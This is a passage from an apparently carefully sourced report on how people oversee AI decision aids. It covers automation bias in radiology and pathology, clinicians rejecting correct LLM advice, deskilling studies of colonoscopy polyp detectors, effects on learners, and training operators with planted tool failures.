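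In the middle column, which has attracted less attention, all three groups departed from correct suggestions about one time in five. The tool was right on 70% of the 40 mammograms. At that rate, combining the two columns with the formula above gives an accuracy of about 62% for inexperienced radiologists, 64% for moderately experienced ones and 71% for very experienced ones. Only the last group would do better than the tool, and only slightly. However, the choice between neighbouring BI-RADS categories is partly a matter of judgement, so some of these disagreements would have made little difference to a patient.

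Experience mattered in a similar way in an experiment with commercial software. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to check 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the AI's marks and once without. The AI had made at least one false mark on ten of the scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the falsely marked spots as certainly normal without the AI and 23.3% with it. They also recommended nine follow-up MRI scans for these spots without the AI and 21 with it. The very experienced readers rated 63.3% of the spots as certainly normal both times.

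The inexperienced readers also gained the most from the tool. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it, so a hospital that withheld the tool from trainees would avoid some needless scans but miss more aneurysms. Some readers followed up false marks without believing them. Two radiologists told the researchers that possible legal consequences would make them feel compelled to act on an AI finding even if they doubted it, and better judgement will not fix that kind of over-reliance.

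The lowest figures come from pathologists. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with the prediction of a working AI model. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA test. In 560 assisted readings, the experts switched to the AI's side of 25% only 67 times. They went from wrong to right in 29 of these cases and from right to wrong in the other 38.

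The 38 cases are about 7% of the total, which Rosbach and colleagues report as the rate of automation bias. The total covers all assisted readings, including those in which the AI was right, so the experts must have accepted a larger share of the wrong advice. Some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people often give different answers when they estimate the same image twice. On average, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth with the AI, even though more of these switches did harm than good, because a tool can improve the average estimate and still do damage near the threshold where doctors decide.

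Half of the readings in each session had a ten-second countdown. Time pressure did not make the experts accept wrong advice more often, with 19 cases in each condition, but their errors in those cases were larger, at 28 percentage points from the truth instead of 19. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations they believed came from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong annotation if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. A call-taking screen that needs one click to accept a priority and six to change it could therefore, by itself, reduce the share of wrong priorities that call-takers correct.

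Wrong advice can also lead people to act wrongly on cases they have assessed correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports a breast-imaging simulation in which trainee radiologists sometimes saw an AI risk estimate that conflicted with the true finding. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. An audit of their readings alone would have missed these errors.

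Whether a tool improves accuracy overall depends partly on how much it helps when it is right. In a radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), right feedback raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8. If those effects stayed the same at any error rate, the tool would improve accuracy overall if it was right in more than about 26% of cases. For students, who gained 13.0 points from right feedback and lost 9.6 from wrong feedback, the figure is about 42%. Both thresholds are well below the two in three implied by Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment, so a single break-even point is unlikely to apply across tasks.

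Comparable figures for control rooms are harder to find. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) used a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had an AI suggestion box that showed the root cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded, and the other worked through the on-screen procedures without it. That comparison can show whether suggestions help, but measuring the two reliance rates requires suggestions that are sometimes wrong. Until someone runs such a trial with plant operators, industrial sites have to use estimates from radiology or from laboratory tasks like Skitka's.

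### Rejecting right advice

The best-known evidence that people may fail to use good advice comes from an American trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six clinical vignettes. Half could use GPT-4 as well as conventional resources, and half had only conventional resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After statistical adjustment, the GPT-4 group scored 2 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 points lower to 8 points higher, so the trial is compatible with a modest benefit or a small harm. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases.

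Some physicians probably saw the right answers and rejected them, but the trial did not measure this. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts and gave the model the full vignette with the questions. The physicians did not have that prompt and asked whatever they liked, so in some cases the model may never have given them the answer it gave the researchers. The score for GPT-4 alone also comes from only three runs through the cases.

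A follow-up trial supports the view that much of the problem lay in how physicians used the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same vignettes and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The clinician and the model each analysed the case, and the model then set out where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Clinicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 85%, those who gave their own answer first finished with 82%, and those who used only conventional resources scored 75%. The model alone did about as well in both trials, so Everett and colleagues attribute the gain to the new way of working.

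Among clinicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw the model's analysis, and fell in 8%. A tool that has already seen the clinician's answer is a weak check on it. In a sample of cases where the clinician answered first, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first.

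Results from other trials are mixed. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five cases, with or without GPT-4. The model raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026). In radiology, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) found that a model's standard output raised physicians' accuracy by 5.0 points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. The format of the advice made a large difference overall, which again suggests that access to a good model is not enough.

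GPT-4 dates from 2023, and models have improved greatly since. Narang, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, reports a study in which even o1-preview, a 2024 model, outperformed physicians on some common reasoning tasks. By the arithmetic at the start of this section, each improvement increases the harm done by rejecting right advice. According to research summarised in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), people rely more on diagnostic automation as it becomes more reliable, but their reliance falls further and further short of what its reliability would justify.

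Some groups may reject right advice more often than they accept wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with members of the public. Automation bias, or accepting wrong advice, appeared in 3.9% of the cadets' responses and 9.0% of the public's. Rejecting right advice was significantly more common than this in both groups. The cadets' background seems to have made them less likely to accept wrong advice but no less likely to reject right advice. The experiment did not cover problems that a tool fails to flag.

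Operators may not know whether they are accepting wrong advice or rejecting right advice. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, had 185 medical students rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they noticed that it had changed their answers, but apparently not whether it had improved them. Surveying staff about their trust in a tool is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how often they make each error.

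### Planted errors and real ones

All these experiments differ from daily work. Participants judging a vignette can't examine the patient or ask a colleague, and nobody is harmed if they answer wrongly. In practice, operators have more ways to catch an error and more reason to try, but they also face interruptions and have other work waiting. Participants usually used the tool for only a session or two. Over a year, an operator might learn where a tool tends to fail, or might stop checking its advice.

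Errors were also far more common than an organisation would accept from a real tool. One group in Qazi and colleagues' trial received wrong advice in half of the vignettes, and the advice in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues was wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms. Researchers need frequent errors to have enough to analyse. If the mammography tool had been wrong 1% of the time, the 27 radiologists would have met about 11 errors in total across all their readings of the 40 images, too few to compare three levels of experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the mammography figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

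Operators would probably catch a smaller share of AI errors if the errors were rarer. One reason to expect this is that people doing visual searches miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory study in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared half of the time, 16% when they appeared 10% of the time and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time.

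The same thing seems to happen to experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital screening service over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. The setting also differed, so rarity may not explain the whole gap, but one would expect radiologists to try harder, and so miss fewer cancers, when they believe the patients are real.

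Evans and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to people wanting more evidence before they call something a target. People also stop searching sooner. Both habits are reasonable when targets are rare, because most doubtful shapes then turn out not to be targets.

These experiments involved rare cancers, not rare AI errors, so applying them to oversight is an inference. It is plausible because a wrong output is a rare target for the person checking it. For example, if three in 1,000 mammograms show cancer and a tool misses one cancer in ten, a radiologist will meet a cancer that the tool missed about once in 3,300 mammograms. Consistent with this inference, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, although even then they detected fewer than people working manually. The Wharton AI & Analytics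 Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on why organisations may have to pay more to motivate reviewers to stay vigilant as errors become less frequent.

A more accurate tool can be safer overall even if operators catch a smaller share of its errors. The tool in the first example is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and the operator accepts 60 of those errors. Suppose a new version is wrong in only ten cases, and the operator, now used to its being right, catches 20% of errors instead of 40%. The operator then accepts eight errors instead of 60. But they also catch only two errors instead of 40, so they provide little protection to an organisation that still relies on them as its main safeguard.

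Laboratory studies cannot show how often operators catch wrong advice in real work, and trials on live work, such as one of cardiac arrest alerts for emergency dispatchers, need very large numbers of cases to capture rare errors. Another way to measure this is to insert test cases into normal work, as Evans and colleagues did with radiologists. None of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case, and the researchers blocked those cases from any official interpretation. A hospital could also insert occasional test cases with known wrong advice, provided that it kept them out of real patients' records and told staff in advance that it would use such cases.

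## Does working with AI erode skills, or keep them from forming?

Operators use their own skills to catch wrong advice, so it matters whether those skills survive daily work with an AI assistant. In a survey of American health workers reported in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. However, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, from four colonoscopy centres in Poland.

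### The Polish colonoscopy study

An adenoma is a type of polyp that can develop into bowel cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, so a patient with five counts the same as a patient with one. Hospitals use the rate to judge quality because higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared this rate before and after the four centres introduced a polyp detector in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial in which the detector was automatically switched on some days and off on others. The 19 endoscopists (doctors who perform colonoscopies) had each done more than 2,000 procedures and averaged 27.6 years of experience. The researchers left out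 the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the detector was introduced, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

In about three months before the detector arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found an adenoma in 145 of the 648 patients they examined with the detector off, or 22.4%. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients. Adjusting for age, sex and alarm symptoms made little difference.

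### What else could explain the fall

With the detector on, the same doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients, or 25.3%. That is no better than the 28.4% before the tool arrived and possibly worse, although the difference could be chance. The result is odd if only unaided skill changed, because a meta-analysis of 20 trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite found that detectors raise the rate by 8.1 points. Perhaps the doctors searched so much less carefully that the tool made up only part of the loss, or perhaps something else lowered detection whether the tool was on or off.

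One possible explanation is a heavier workload. Poland paused its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies, the only kind the study counted, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that a busier schedule may have left the doctors tired or short of time. However, screening colonoscopies stopped as the diagnostic ones increased, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies did.

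A change in the patients seems a more likely explanation. People from a waiting list may have fewer adenomas. The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The researchers adjusted for both, though for age only as under or over 60. They did not know why 35% of the patients in the first period and 40% in the second had come for a colonoscopy, and statistical adjustment cannot make up for that missing information. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also finds it unclear how the researchers selected the patients. The centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 colonoscopies to the first period, and these numbers are surprisingly similar if the study included every eligible patient.

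Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal ones, per colonoscopy before the tool arrived (0.062) as they did afterwards with it off (0.063). They also found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. This doesn't explain the fall, but it makes the harm to patients less certain. It is also slight evidence against a change in the patients, since people with fewer adenomas should have fewer advanced ones too. However, patients with at least one adenoma had an average of 1.9 in both periods, and that average should have dropped if doctors were overlooking more of them. Both pieces of evidence are weak because there were so few cases. The confidence interval for advanced adenomas includes a fall of nearly half.

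Regression to the mean may also have played a part. A centre with an unusually high rate over a few months has usually had some luck, and its next rate tends to be lower. The results for each centre look partly like this:

| Centre | Before the detector | After, with the detector off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Centre 3 had the highest starting rate and the largest fall. When it is excluded, the combined rate for the other three centres still fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, though by a rough calculation the confidence interval just includes no change. If the changes were due to chance alone, rates should have risen at the centres that started low, but those fell slightly too. Regression to the mean is therefore a better explanation for the uneven size of the falls than for the fall in the overall rate.

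The doctors' results were uneven as well. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be chance. It's hard to see why a doctor's sex would matter here. More likely, a few doctors with high starting rates caused most of the drop, since the five women account for about two-thirds of the missing 39 patients.

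A different mix of patients, a heavier schedule, a lucky first period or a change of habits could each have lowered the rate without any doctor losing skill. Osmani doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose real skill in three months, and thinks they may have started working differently on days without the tool. According to the Czech news report *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí* (Centrum.cz), co-author Marcin Romańczyk acknowledged that the team could not tell whether the doctors saw less or examined patients differently. The team also did not check whether the rate later recovered.

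Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, call the change "skill reallocation". If a tool reliably finds polyps, doctors practise searching less and may focus more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. On this view, the change is unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is off or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating, which seems right.

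If the effect is real, it also complicates the evidence that detectors work. In the second period, detection was 25.3% with the tool and 22.4% without it, an apparent benefit of 2.9 points. But even with the tool, detection was 3.1 points lower than the 28.4% recorded before the tool arrived. A hospital that compared only its days with and without the tool could conclude that the tool was helping while detection got worse overall. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit in this way. Zhou replies that we would first need to know whether doctors in those trials' comparison groups had been using AI.

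### Japan and Norway

A Japanese study suggests the opposite. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre had installed a detector in half of its endoscopy rooms, and the researchers matched 2,356 patients from those rooms to 2,356 similar patients from the rooms without one. They tracked detection with a cumulative sum, a running total of how far results are above or below a target, which reveals a steady improvement or decline sooner than yearly averages would.

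Detection without the tool did not decline over the three years. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before they had the tool got better at finding them without it, while those who had started below 25% stayed about the same. This is almost the reverse of the Polish result, where the centres with the highest starting rates declined the most.

The length of the studies may explain part of the difference. Doctors might search less carefully in the first few months with a new tool and then recover. A three-month study would then show the dip, but a three-year trend might not. Doctors also tend to improve with time for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) welcomes the Japanese result but notes that it comes from a single centre and that the research team included developers of the detector. It also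 attributes the Polish fall especially to less experienced endoscopists, which is a mistake, because the Polish study included none.

The Japanese study led to an exchange of letters in the journal *Endoscopy*. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed in the study's supplementary data that doctors found more large adenomas, and invasive cancer at more than twice the rate, in the rooms without the tool. They suggest that the detector may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. If so, a doctor could maintain a good adenoma detection rate while missing large adenomas and cancers.

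*Reply to Henry and East* (Okumura et al., 2026) reports 31 invasive cancers (1.8%) without the tool and 16 (0.7%) with it, and 79 high-grade adenomas (4.6%) without the tool and 72 (3.0%) with it. The percentages without the tool don't fit the counts if 2,356 patients were examined without it, because 31 would then be 1.3% and 79 would be 3.4%. Going by the counts, the difference in high-grade adenomas nearly disappears, but doctors still found about twice as many cancers without the tool.

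The group argues that the tool mainly helps with small, subtle growths, whereas these cancers averaged 20.6 mm across. It concludes that the patients in the two sets of rooms probably differed in some way that the matching missed. That is plausible, but it also weakens the reassuring result, because such a difference could have kept the detection rate up in the rooms without the tool.

The most useful newer test is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI tool, while they had it, and after it was removed. Yuichi Mori is also an author of the Polish study. The researchers counted how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that Norway's national registry already collects.

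| Endoscopists | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The tool helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. After it was removed, neither group was clearly better or worse than at the start. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but mostly because those with lower rates did a smaller share of the colonoscopies in the last phase. The gain almost vanished once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each one.

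Pedersen and colleagues explain the contrast with Poland by the timing of the measurement. The Polish doctors worked without the tool on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore be temporary once doctors stop using the tool for good. That would be good for their long-term skills but less reassuring for a hospital that has an outage. An outage is closer to the Polish days without AI, because it affects doctors who used the tool recently and expect it back soon.

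The Norwegian study also can't rule out a loss of roughly the Polish size. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall in detection from 28.3% to about 23%. It excluded polyps under 5 mm, which may account for much of the Polish fall. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, and there was no comparison group that never had the tool, so the study can't show how much the inexperienced doctors would have improved without it. A trainee whose skill stays the same may have missed out on improvement, but some research that Pedersen and colleagues cite suggests that detection levels off after about 300 colonoscopies, so these doctors may have had little left to gain.

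Budzyń and colleagues called for a randomised crossover trial, in which doctors work for long periods with and without the AI tool, in random order. Such a trial would be much more convincing than the current colonoscopy evidence, which suggests that detection may fall in the short term when the tool is off but doesn't show lasting damage.

### A decade with the same software

The colonoscopy studies cover a few years at most, and a skill might fade over a longer time. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2018) describes accountants who had relied on software for a routine part of their work for about a decade. When their company stopped using the software, it became clear that they had lost the skills to do that work themselves.

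This case involved one company and conventional software, so it is weak evidence of how often AI will have the same effect. It does show how a loss of skill can stay hidden. The accounts were correct as long as the software ran, so nobody had any reason to check what the accountants could do without it. Their skills would probably fade further than those of an endoscopist using a polyp detector, because the accountants had handed over the whole task, while the endoscopist still looks at every image.

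### People who are still learning

Trainees have less skill to lose, so the main worry for them is never-skilling. The clearest experiments come from outside medicine.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software engineers who wrote Python code at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, then took a quiz on it without AI.

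Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a summary by the AI company where Tamkin works, reports that the engineers who had AI learned less on average, scoring 50% against 67% for those who did not. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The engineers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

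The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. The engineers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them unaided, which is probably how they learned. Engineers also need debugging skills to check AI-written code, so a trainee who lets the assistant deal with every error may end up unable to supervise it.

How the engineers used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by pattern of use. Twelve people mostly let the assistant write or repair the code, and their groups averaged between 24% and 39% on the quiz. Another twelve asked for explanations, with or without code, and averaged about 69%, much the same as the engineers without AI. The seven of them who asked only conceptual questions were also faster than everyone except the four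 who had handed over the whole job. However, the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been stronger learners.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 participants in total. The first two used fraction problems and the third used reading comprehension. Some participants worked through a set of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and others worked without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

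| Experiment | Solved after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had a flaw that the researchers acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. Six people dropped out of the AI group during the checks, compared with 43 from the group without AI. The second experiment gives a more reliable result for fractions because it tested participants before the practice problems. There, the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

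These experiments give a rough way to separate ability from effort. If participants who had used AI would have solved every one of the extra problems they skipped, skipping would account for 9 points of the 17-point gap in the first experiment, 3 of 6 in the second and 7 of 13 in the third. So skipping explains at most about half of the gap. The rest comes from wrong answers, although some of those may also reflect people trying less hard.

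A quarter of an hour is too short for people to forget how to add fractions, but the participants without AI had just practised on the same kind of problem, and many of those with AI had not. In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly used AI for direct answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had used it for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had it. Participants had again chosen for themselves how to use the AI. They also knew that their pay did not depend on their answers, and the researchers tested them only once, right after removing the AI.

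Longer studies have found both harm and benefit. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews a trial by Barcaui with 120 participants, in which those with unrestricted access to a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In another trial, by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised scores on a later supervised test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. People who had used the assistant to explain ideas gained the most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

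Trials that compare different versions of a tool are more informative, because the researchers decide who gets which version. Bastani and colleagues gave about 1,000 high-school students ordinary GPT-4, a version that offered hints instead of solutions, or no AI while they practised mathematics. Ordinary GPT-4 raised scores on the practice problems by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did about as well on the exam as students who had practised without AI. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues with 968 participants, people who practised empathic communication and had their attempts assessed by AI improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures. That may be the most relevant result for new emergency call-takers, who must learn to speak with frightened people.

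Fan concludes that the outcome seems to depend on whether the person or the AI does the thinking. This is a plausible hypothesis but still unproven, because the trials randomised what the tool offered, not how people thought while using it. It fits the evidence better than a general claim that AI helps or harms learning.

### What this means for clinical trainees

Studies of medical trainees often report how well they do with the tool on. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, for example, inexperienced radiologists found more aneurysms with AI than without it. In a small subgroup of *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*, trainees found adenomas in 51.5% of patients when they used a detector and 27.2% when they didn't. Patients benefit immediately from better detection. But Bastani's students also did much better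 with ordinary GPT-4 on, and then did worse in the exam, so good results with a tool are no evidence that a trainee is learning.

Few studies have looked at what trainees can do after training with AI. Pedersen and colleagues found no clear gain or loss among the inexperienced Norwegian doctors. A retrospective study by Orzeszko and colleagues, which Okumura's group cites, reported that trainees who started out with a detector later performed better-quality colonoscopies. Neither study suggests that a polyp detector stops trainees from learning, though trainees who learn with one may differ in other ways from those who don't.

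A polyp detector might do less harm than a chatbot, or even help, because it can give trainees feedback they would not otherwise get. Someone who gets a fraction wrong in an experiment sees the right answer on the screen, but an endoscopist who overlooks a polyp usually doesn't find out unless a detector marks it with a box a second later. If the box appears before the trainee has had time to look, however, the trainee may learn to wait for boxes instead of searching. In an experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy with a detector on.

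The results from programming and fractions apply best to other tools that give people a finished answer. A junior doctor who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis, or a new call-taker who accepts a drafted incident summary, is in much the same position as the engineers who let the assistant write their code. The results apply less well to experienced staff, who already have the skill, and to tools that do only part of a task. The effect sizes probably don't apply at all, because a hospital trainee practises for years under supervision and has better reasons to try hard than an online volunteer paid a flat fee.

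### Telling lost ability from lower effort

The doctors in Poland may have become worse at recognising adenomas. Or they may have been as able as ever but searched less thoroughly on days without the tool, perhaps because they had got used to its help. Patients are worse off either way, but the remedies differ. Lost ability calls for practice, while lower effort might improve within a week if doctors knew that someone was checking their results. The following measurements would help to distinguish them:

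| Measurement without the tool | If ability has faded | If effort has dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent inspecting the bowel, and eye movements | About the same as before | Shorter inspections, narrower search |
| A test on recorded videos with known polyps | Worse than before | About the same, since people try hard in a test |
| Routine results after permanent removal of the tool | Slow recovery with practice | Quick recovery |

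The Polish study lacked the simplest of these because it had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The categories also overlap. Someone who searches carelessly for long enough will probably lose the ability to search well. A video test measures how well doctors recognise polyps but not how well they handle the camera.

To show that the tool caused a change, researchers would also need to randomly assign some doctors to start using it and others to continue without it, then measure both groups with the tool off over the same months. A paused screening programme would then affect both groups equally. A second doctor could re-examine some of the patients to show how many adenomas the first had missed, which would remove most of the uncertainty about the mix of patients.

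Such a trial would have to be fairly large. The usual formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is

colonoscopies needed per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives about 820 colonoscopies in each group for a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, and about 3,400 in each group for a fall half that size. The real numbers would be higher, because colonoscopies by the same doctor tend to have similar results and so provide less information than the same number by different doctors.

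A single hospital can't run a trial of that size, but it can record how its staff perform before a tool arrives. The Polish researchers could make their comparison only because they had results from before the detector was introduced. A hospital that starts measuring after that point can compare results with the tool on and off, but it can't tell whether both are worse than its doctors' earlier results.

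## What should operators be taught before they use an AI tool, and does the training work?

A hospital that records how its staff perform before a tool arrives can also train them then, but staff often start using AI before they are trained. *Hospitalists Are Already Using AI* (Maw, Pandita and Burden, 2026) cites a survey in which two-thirds of hospitalists, doctors who look after patients on the wards, used AI in their clinical work, largely without their health system's involvement.

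A course in "AI training" may contain any of four things, and the evidence for them differs a lot.

General AI literacy covers what AI tools do as a class, how they go wrong and who stays responsible. A trainee might have to explain why a fluent transcript can contain a sentence that nobody spoke.

Training on known weaknesses covers one product, and preferably one version of it. For example, a nurse might have to pick out the ward patients whose sepsis score is unreliable because they have just arrived and have no blood count yet. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) recommends this kind of training and suggests that clinicians ask how accurate a tool is, which patients it works less well for and whether it tends to invent things.

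In failure practice, trainees work on cases where the tool is wrong and then learn the right answer. A trainee radiologist might read 30 scans, including some where the tool added a false mark and some where it left out a mark it should have made.

In rejection drills, operators practise what to do after rejecting the tool's output. A control-room operator who doubts a predicted bearing life might have to take a separate vibration reading, decide whether the pump can run overnight, and tell the engineer who had planned around the prediction. Without such drills, operators may recognise a wrong answer but not know what to do instead.

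### Letting trainees see the tool fail

The strongest evidence is for practice with tool failures, and comes from a laboratory in Berlin. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when it detected a fault, named the cause and proposed a repair. The students could check the aid's diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

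The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and fix faults by hand. In a second session, they practised with the aid on ten faults. The researchers warned all of them that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter gave them feedback on their own detection after each 20-minute block. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly. All the students then took a 100-minute test with 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and gave a false diagnosis for the last.

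When the aid first missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only been warned failed to notice it in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. These percentages suggest about eight students out of ten and two out of eleven, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, though chance alone is unlikely to explain it. When the aid missed a second fault, the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% failed to notice in time). The warned students seem to have learned from experiencing the first failure what the warning had not taught them.

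The same training did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. About 74% of them accepted the false one at the end, with almost equal numbers in both groups. The Berlin researchers also ran a companion experiment with 24 participants, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training instead of missing faults. Bahner and colleagues report that those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look for faults any more than others while the aid was silent. So practice seems to protect people only against the kind of failure they have practised on. For example, a call-taker who has trained on misheard addresses may still not notice when a summary leaves out a second casualty.

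A larger experiment found that practice can also make people less likely to accept wrong diagnoses. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used a newer version of the same simulation with 88 students who had first passed a 45-minute test of their unaided skill. The researchers warned all of them to always cross-check the aid's diagnoses. Half then received a wrong diagnosis at the start of their session. When the aid gave everyone a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of the 44 students who had already seen one followed it (4.5%), compared with nine of the other 44 (20.4%).

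The students who experienced a failure early on looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others, and did not take significantly longer. The effect lasted through two hours of work, during which the aid was right 20 times in a row. The experiment ended the same day, so it can't show whether one bad experience in training still affects how operators check the aid six months later.

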